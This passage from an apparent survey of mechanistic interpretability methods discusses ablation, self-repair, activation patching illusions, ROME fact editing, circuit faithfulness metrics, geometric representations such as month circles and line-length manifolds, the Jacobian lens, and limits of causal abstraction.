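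Some of this recovery did not come from backups. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lower it less after an ablation removes the attention output that supports it. The same measured effect can therefore have two different causes:

| | The head | The other component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
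| Counterweight, intact model | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Counterweight, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls by 1 in both cases. That drop understates what the head was doing if the other component is a backup, but it accurately measures the head's net effect if the other component is a counterweight, which was already cancelling most of the head's effect.

Recent studies disagree about the main cause of compensation after ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation occurs because ablation reduces opposition to the answer that was already present in the intact model. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the same signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes more of the compensation to the remaining components contributing more to the right answer. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, these increased contributions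 made up 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of compensation. The rest came from weaker suppression and a change in the final normalisation. The two accounts may overlap, since a component that stops opposing the answer also contributes more to it.

Compensation also occurred in the second study when the weights were stored less precisely and every head was left running, so it isn't unique to ablation. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models for tabular data, although one model did not recover from changes to its early layers.

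Self-repair is usually incomplete, so it weakens the evidence for a component but doesn't completely hide it. It may also have caused the unexplained patching results in Chinchilla. Researchers can limit self-repair by freezing later components, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, or by removing likely backups together.

### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose two neurons have the values (4, 0) for singular nouns and (0, 4) for plural ones. Mean ablation sets them to (2, 2). A later neuron that fires only when both values exceed 1 would fire during the experiment but never on a real prompt, so any effect it had on the output would not show how the model normally handles nouns.

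Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it triggers a mechanism the model does not otherwise use. They adapt a training loss to keep altered activations closer to natural ones.

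Keeping an intervention close to the network's normal activations reduces the risk of a misleading result, but distance alone cannot identify which results are misleading. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, a measure of divergence responds to both misleading and sound interventions, and for a real network nobody has a list of the interventions that worked for the right reason.

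### When a patch creates its own pathway

The problem is worse when researchers search for the direction to patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal. The output ignores the first, and the second is always 0.

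Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values of the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched values are therefore

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success, although the third unit still holds its old value of 1. The first unit supplied a difference between the runs that the output normally ignores, and the patch turned it into activity in the second unit, which is normally dormant.

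Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. The aim was to make the model treat the names as if they had appeared in the opposite order, and so choose the wrong one. They tried this in an MLP layer that the original circuit did not include, and in the residual stream just after it. A fall of 100 percent in the logit difference means that the two names are tied:

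| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

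Patching the MLP direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that DAS can succeed where the model has learned nothing relevant.

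In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the check for ignored parts to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that the output drops from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject a genuine direction.

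That figure depends on leaving the direction shorter after removing the ignored part. Rescaling it to length 1, as an ordinary patch requires, brings the output back to 5, but the same is true for the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network is therefore a poor place to try this check. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network because rotating the hidden units can swap the roles of the two directions.

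Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They see a direction that flips only 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a few components with such an effect could together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, which almost any method could fit. The experiment with names does not have this flaw, because its test sentences used different names and templates from its training sentences.

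A 2026 analysis explains how a part can have more effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If this held exactly for the MLP layer, then

−8 = 46.7 + effect of the rest

so the rest of the layer would push the output back by about 55 points. A larger effect than the whole therefore means that the remaining parts oppose it. It does not mean that the method has isolated the concept more cleanly.

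DAS tends to find such directions because its usual objective rewards ever larger effects. On film reviews, one learned direction just before the output of a small Qwen model had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the input, and this removed most of the excess across fourteen models. The effect of the direction in GPT-2's residual stream is probably also somewhat inflated, since it was 17 points larger than the effect of replacing the whole stream, but the evidence for this direction is still far stronger than for the MLP direction.

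### Finding a fact and changing it

Patching can also show where a model retrieves a fact, and Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing for this purpose in 2022. They add random noise to the subject of a prompt, then restore internal vectors from a run without noise to see which ones bring back the right answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. On average, the largest effects came from early MLP layers. It seems natural to edit a fact where the model retrieves it, so they developed ROME, which edits one weight matrix in such a layer to produce a new answer.

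ROME worked well, but later evidence did not support the reason for choosing that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, facts with strong traces at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there. The correlation between trace strength and edit success at that layer was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

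ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. This limits the statistical analysis, but it also supports the main conclusion that edits succeed at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues then designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped predict success on that version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

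Dormant pathways are a possible explanation. Makelov and colleagues found that intervening on a single direction in an MLP layer can often reproduce the effect of a ROME edit. When they removed the part of that direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit may therefore create a new route to the desired answer in a layer that had no part in retrieving the original answer.

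However, changing one answer is a weak test of an edit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods based on causal tracing do poorly at preserving similar but unrelated facts. Finding the right location may matter more for avoiding these side effects than for changing the target answer.

Targeting specific components may matter more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that targeted methods reportedly do much better than random ones at tasks such as unlearning. It proposes that this is because facts depend mostly on MLP layers, whose role changes little during further training, while circuits made of attention heads tend to move. A map of such a circuit could be correct when researchers draw it but out of date by the time they use it to guide training.

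### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Researchers usually judge a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. Arora and colleagues use a common formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is an average score on the task, such as the logit difference, and "nothing" is the score with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the subtraction. Their circuit kept 3.10 of the 3.56 units, or 87 percent.

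That number depends heavily on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0 to above 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. They also compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination of these choices.

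A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 percent. Averaging the two ratios, 50 and 200 percent, gives 125 percent. Neither figure shows that the circuit is off by a factor of two on each prompt. In GPT-2 small, Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

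Two ablation methods can give different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues examined this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

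The choice of ablation therefore helps define the task. Miller and colleagues recommend mean ablation for explaining how GPT-2 selects "Mary" once it is going to produce a name, and zero ablation for also explaining how it comes to produce a name at all.

The scores are no more stable in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested models with at least 410 million parameters under zero ablation. Circuits kept 35 to 90 percent accuracy when all outgoing connections of the chosen components stayed intact, but at most 0.5 percent when only the chosen connections did. A circuit can score well in the first test because connections outside it still contribute to the output.

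A high score can also come from removing components that were interfering with the behaviour. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found sets of heads in a Llama model that scored well alone under zero ablation, but removing them from the full model did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. Arora and colleagues therefore also measure completeness, meaning whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour.

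Wang and colleagues tested completeness more strictly by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They found similar behaviour when they removed random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets whose removal left the logit differences up to 3.09 units apart, or 87 percent of the original value. The circuit therefore accounted well for the intact model's average behaviour but poorly for how the model behaved after heads were removed.

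Newer methods have the same difficulty. The OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that even its unusually simple circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations between inputs whenever the explanation treats them as equivalent. It argues that mean ablation is a reasonable compromise. Activation patching gave good scores more easily but produced less complete circuits.

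### What a careful intervention establishes

When two runs on the same prompt differ only in one altered value, that alteration must have caused any change in the output. Biologists and economists almost never get to run such a clean experiment. The comparison establishes a causal fact about that prompt, that replacement value and that output.

Researchers need more evidence to say that the model normally uses the component in this way. For a learned direction, the most useful check is to patch the whole component as well and to test on prompts not used to train the direction. For a head, researchers can test whether it is sufficient and whether it is necessary, and try more than one replacement value. If the effect persists, it is much less likely to depend on a backup, an unnatural activation or one choice of prompt.

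The best evidence for an explanation built from interventions is a successful new prediction about the unmodified model. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

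Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis of the original sentences had not covered.

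## Geometric structure that passed causal tests

Some geometric patterns have held up under intervention. If a model arranges the months on a circle and uses that circle, moving the vector for March a quarter of the way round should make the model answer June. An equally large change in a random direction should not. Researchers should also be able to find the later heads or neurons that read the position on the circle. Otherwise, the intervention might work through a route that the model does not normally use.

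### Months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent months and weekdays as circles, and treats these circles as units the models compute with. The pattern suggests a way to do calendar arithmetic. If month number m is at an angle of 30m degrees, adding k months means turning by 30k degrees. August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months turns it by 180 to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or February. But having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic, since GPT-2 has it too and does very poorly on these questions.

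In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for the layers at which representations of months affect the answer. They combined twelve starting months with twelve intervals to make 144 prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from June is". They took the month with the highest logit as the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 95 percent right, Mistral 7B 85 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B 70 percent.

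To steer the input from June to August, they averaged the vectors at the position of each month and added the difference:

V = average vector for August − average vector for June

They did the same for the interval. To steer the output, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted, averaged each group's vectors at the last word, and added the difference between two groups' averages at that position. They then measured how far, in logits, the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one.

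Steering the input worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and steering the output worked in the last third, with a sharp change between them. The same pattern appeared for days of the week and hours on a clock. Some of this follows from how transformers work. Once attention heads have copied the month to the last word, changing it at its original position is too late to affect the answer. Before that, the vector at the last word contains little information about the answer. The experiment therefore shows in which layers the month is copied, but not whether the model uses the circular arrangement, because steering with differences between averages could work just as well if the twelve months were arranged at random.

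Haim and McNamee then separated a vector's direction from its length:

| What they changed | At the month or interval | At the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and length | Worked in the first two-thirds of layers | Worked in the last third |
| Direction only | Little effect | Worked in the last third |
| Length only | Little effect | Little effect |

They also compared vectors for different words in Wikipedia text. In the later layers, the angle between two vectors tracked how much the model's next-word predictions differed, while straight-line distance did not reliably. They suggest that direction determines which word has the highest logit, while length determines only how far that logit exceeds the others. The final vector's length doesn't have even this effect, because all three models normalise the vector before computing logits. The result is more informative about the layers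 before that, where a longer vector would be harder for later layers to rotate. Changing only the direction failed at the input, which is odd because a month's direction should contain most of what distinguishes it from other months.

### Addition in base 10

Llama 3.1 8B does not seem to do calendar arithmetic by rotating a circular representation of the months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search and found that the model combines the month with the interval at the last word, in the MLP of layer 18. But probes could not reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

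To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". When they patched from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14.

The most informative comparison is between sums such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. They would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so a patch from that circle would have the same effect for both. In the experiment, the two produced different numbers. Patches from months to addition gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

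The model does use circles for this addition, but they are circles for ordinary numbers. It represents a sum n by several points

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 are all at the same point, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the larger circles separate 14 from 24.

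Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained only on addition prompts, then used them to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. Moving the position on a circle to that of a different sum changed the answer to the matching month or day. Distributed alignment search can find directions that a model does not normally use, but such a direction found on sums would probably not control months as well. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger to get this effect, so other information probably contributes to the answer too.

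They also found that 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2 percent of that MLP, produce the circles. These neurons form groups, and each group writes to the circle of one period. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. How later layers turn a sum of 14 into February remains unknown. This conversion seems to cause many of the model's mistakes. Patching showed that the model had computed the right sum in 63 percent of the months questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October.

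The circle of months matters once the model has an answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, worked at layer 28 of the same model. They drew a smooth curve through the average vectors for the twelve answers, then steered between months either along the curve or in a straight line. On a perfect circle, the straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months, while the route round the circle passes through April or October.

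Along the curve, the model's probability moved smoothly from each month to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between months that are not adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any month. Distance along the curve also correlated better with differences in the output probabilities (0.89) than straight-line distance did (0.53).

Part of this success is expected, because the curve goes through the average vector for every month, and inserting the average vector for April should produce "April". A test in the other direction is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output pass through the months in order, and the path they found bent in the same way as the curve.

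### Counting characters in a line

The best-understood case is predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum" with a full stop. This needs ten characters including the space, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to work out all these lengths.

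Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 percent of their variation. A curve can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart without making the vectors for large counts enormous. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but that did not establish that the model stored the count as a distance along a single direction.

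Removing these six dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the average vector for a count of 42 characters with the averages for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

They then found attention heads that read the curve. A second curve, at each line break, represents the width of the line that has just ended. The heads' QK circuits rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with two dimensions, a count i has the angle ωi, a width k has the angle ωk, and the head adds a fixed rotation of ωr. Its attention score is then proportional to

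cos(ω(k − i − r))

which is highest when r characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the count and the width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the result would have no peak at the end of the line.

In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key weights were applied, the best-matching pairs had a similarity close to 1, with the count and width in each pair differing by a few characters. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Rescaling the queries and keys could change these cosines, but not which pairs have the largest dot product. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the others must exist.

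Their account also led to a prediction about the unmodified model. Some heads that measure line width normally attend from one line break to the previous one, though at least one does unrelated things in other text. In records of changes to source code, these heads also attend to the marker "@@". The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line, and the model no longer predicted a line break. They also tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most left the line break as the top prediction, and the pairs that disrupted it tended to draw the heads' attention away.

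Other models have similar curves. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, looked for them in four open models, including Gemma-2-9B and the much smaller Pythia-410m. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found one in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its three main dimensions sharply increased errors, while removing three random ones had little or no effect. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer in which removing the dimensions used for counting had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

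### Training a model on the shape

The circles and curves in real models are noisy versions of ideal shapes. Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to make them cleaner, without ever telling it whether its answers were right. For months, they used the base-10 circles at layer 18. The target for a value v on the circle of period T was

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

rotated and scaled to match the model's existing circle. The main term of the loss was the squared distance between this target and the model's average vector for v. A second term controlled how widely individual prompts scattered around that average. The training did use information about the question, namely that June is 6 and "four months" is 4, but not the answer.

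The test included intervals of up to 95 months, which the original model handled badly. For line breaks, the researchers trained the curve for character counts and measured how many characters separated the model's line break from the correct one.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on months | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on the answers | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
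| Trained only on the shape | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Original with the improved shape patched in | 37.3% | 12.9 characters |

On the months task, training on the shape worked about as well as ordinary training, and on line breaks it achieved about two-thirds of ordinary training's improvement. This is a practical success because the researchers used an account of the model's internal computation to correct errors.

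The last row makes the success harder to explain. If noise in the circles had caused the errors, patching in cleaner circles should have corrected many of those errors. On the months task, it helped no more than patching a random set of directions. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by patching the 16 directions that had changed most during training, so much of the benefit lay outside the trained shape. The clean shape could still be necessary if the answer also depends on something else that is still faulty. But training a model towards a shape can evidently improve it for reasons that a description of the shape doesn't include.

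Some evidence comes from a less mathematical task. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models learn which response to give to each of several nonsense words, then reversed all the rules without warning. A model that understands the reversal can correct all its responses after a single mistake. Training the higher layers towards a geometry that separates the current rules from the words made this kind of inference 2.7 times as common.

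### Reading a vector by its effects

These studies began with a shape that researchers had reason to expect. The Jacobian lens, which revealed "spider" in the middle of Claude's computation, needs no such guess. It assigns a direction to each word in the vocabulary according to how vectors affect the model's later outputs. For a layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines

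J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the average covers many prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Each entry of this matrix estimates how much one coordinate of the final vector changes when one coordinate at layer ℓ changes slightly. The readout of a vector h is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix.

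Suppose the later layers of a model swap two coordinates, so that a mid-layer vector (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) at the end. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to (1, 0) and lists the wrong word. The Jacobian lens includes the swap in J_ℓ and lists the right one. It also avoids the problem that rescaling causes for cosines. If someone rewrote every vector h at that layer as Ah and adjusted the later weights to match, J_ℓ would become J_ℓA⁻¹, and the readout would stay the same.

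The average is useful because it separates a vector's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. But if a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the rest, the two effects cancel and the lens shows nothing.

J-lens readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise, and researchers have proposed two corrections. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes the noise to errors that build up as the calculation runs backwards through the layers, and reduces them by treating some nonlinear factors, such as the divisor in normalisation, as constants. For a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. On nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for such intermediate concepts also harmed accuracy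 more than removing the J-lens directions. On the smallest models, R-lens readouts were no clearer than those of J-lens.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine this correction with another. They sort activations into clusters, compute a separate matrix for each, and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. They report that the result shows intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version, but call the work preliminary.

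How well the original lens works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 small, even on a task where the theory predicts it should do better. The replication used at most 150 text sequences instead of about 1,000, though increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example as a source of hypotheses about strange behaviour.

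Barez and colleagues point out that the lens works mainly with single tokens. It would therefore probably miss the curve for character counts, which affects where a line ends without making the model likely to output "forty-two".

### Known answers and known shapes

The calendar and line-break tasks are unusually easy to study because a short program can compute the right answer to every prompt, and months and character counts have an obvious order, so researchers know roughly what shape to expect. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and it might handle "four months before July" differently.

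Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for letters, ages, positions on a graph that the model learned from its prompt, and the position of a car in a video model. These cases are more varied, but the researchers still knew the structure in advance. Nobody knows what values a model's reasons for refusing a request might take, or whether those values have any order. A researcher could fit a curve to the activations afterwards, but would have no prior prediction to test with an intervention.

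Even for line breaks, the explanation began with sparse features rather than geometry. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they had not realised that the model represents the width of a line separately from the current count. They learned what to look for from sparse features, and relied entirely on features for the parts of the computation that concern meaning. They suspect the curves were so clear because the model does this task so well. Todd and colleagues expect shapes to be most distorted for values that are rare in the training data, and Llama made most of its errors on long intervals and wide lines. Geometry may therefore be hardest to read where models make mistakes, which is where people most need an explanation.

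## When several causal explanations fit the same network

Researchers studying calendar arithmetic guessed which steps the network takes and then looked for those steps in its activations. Causal abstraction formalizes this approach. It starts from a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and tests whether a network responds to interventions as the causal model does. A high score on this test doesn't by itself show that the network carries out the proposed steps, because several different causal models can get a perfect score on one network, and some methods give perfect scores to untrained networks.

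### Testing an algorithm for addition

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. It might add x and y first, or y and z first, or all three at once. We cannot tell which from its answers, because all three methods give the same total.

To test the first option, researchers choose a map, or alignment, that links the variable x + y to some of the network's activations. They then carry out an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. They run the network on a base problem, such as 1 + 2 + 3, and on a source problem, such as 4 + 6 + 9, and copy the chosen activations from the source run into the base run. Each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

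| What the copied activations represent | Predicted answer to 1 + 2 + 3 |
|---|---|
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

One pair of problems is not enough to tell the explanations apart. If the source problem were 4 + 5 + 6, all three partial sums would predict 12. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network under that map if the two agree after every matching intervention.

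*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the addition example to illustrate the method. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same example with a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it compares five causal models: one in which the network has added nothing yet, three in which it has added one pair (a different pair in each), and one in which it has added all three numbers. The task illustrates explanations that are only partly faithful, which the paper proposes combining.

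### Learning the map as a rotation

Early work on causal abstraction assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which this assumption fails. A network receives p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

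h₁ = cos(20°) p − sin(20°) q

h₂ = sin(20°) p + cos(20°) q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. These answers are always right.

Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. If h₁ represented p, copying it from the source should change the answer to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "false". The copy fails because each neuron mixes p and q. If the researcher first rotates (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's value and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

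Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used to find single directions, can learn a whole rotation R of this kind by gradient descent. It leaves the network's weights alone and replaces a base activation with

R⁻¹ (R h_base, with chosen coordinates taken from R h_source)

It adjusts R until the network's answers after these swaps match the causal model's as closely as possible. Researchers have to decide how many coordinates each variable gets, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns that number too.

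Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network trained on a task used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects are identical in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. Its IIA was 100 percent for a causal model that makes the two comparisons separately and then compares the results.

They also got 100 percent for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The variable they tested was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the activations for this variable could be split into one part for each word. The network had stored the two words side by side, and nothing at that location represented the relation between them, so the natural reading of the variable was wrong despite the simple map and perfect score.

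### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Any reversible function will do, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test trivial. Given five premises, one can match a network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task:

| Premise | Why the proof needs it | Is it realistic? |
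|---|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one by one | This leaves many hidden states unused | Yes, since texts are finite strings |
| Different inputs always give different hidden states | The map can tell from a state what the input was | Almost certainly true of untrained transformers, ignoring rounding |
| At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it | The map can choose a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires | It seems to hold in practice, though a language model's output layer could rule some outputs out |
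| The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order | Each variable gets its own coordinate, with one left over in each layer | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | It agrees with the algorithm before any intervention | Usually, since people rarely try to explain how a network does something it cannot do |

The addition example shows how the proof works. Because the hidden state identifies the input, the map can look up x, y and z, add x and y itself, and put the result in one coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates might hold 10 for x + y and 3 for z. The map then converts these coordinates into a hidden state for which the network outputs 13. The swap gives exactly the predicted output even if the network never adds x and y, because the map has added them. The same method could produce a map for y + z.

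Researchers who allow only rotations will miss any variable that the network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow every reversible map, they can't tell from a perfect match which algorithm the network uses.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps in practice. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can be made more powerful by adding layers. On the task with four objects, this gave an IIA of over 80 percent for a small network with random weights. (The answer is yes or no, so guessing would get about 50 percent.)

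The next test used the sentences about Mary and John and the Pythia language models. The algorithm had one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With the powerful map, IIA reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models cannot do the task at all. The fifth premise is therefore false for them, and both the ability and the algorithm had to come from the map.

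No map scored much above 50 percent on one of the algorithms for the four objects, which copies the first object and works out everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited set of examples.

### Three ways to rule out bad maps

The easiest response is to keep allowing only rotations or other linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps became more successful during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. The circle of months lies in a plane that a linear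 map can isolate, so it is not an exception.

Allowing only linear maps means assuming that language models represent information linearly, which is uncertain because small recurrent networks use non-linear representations. Linear maps are also not always faithful to the model. In Pythia, some scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves. A search over linear directions can also succeed through a normally dormant pathway.

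Another response is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, IIA was low. This is good evidence that the maps had memorised names, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about linearity. But the test inputs must differ from the training inputs in a relevant way, because the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

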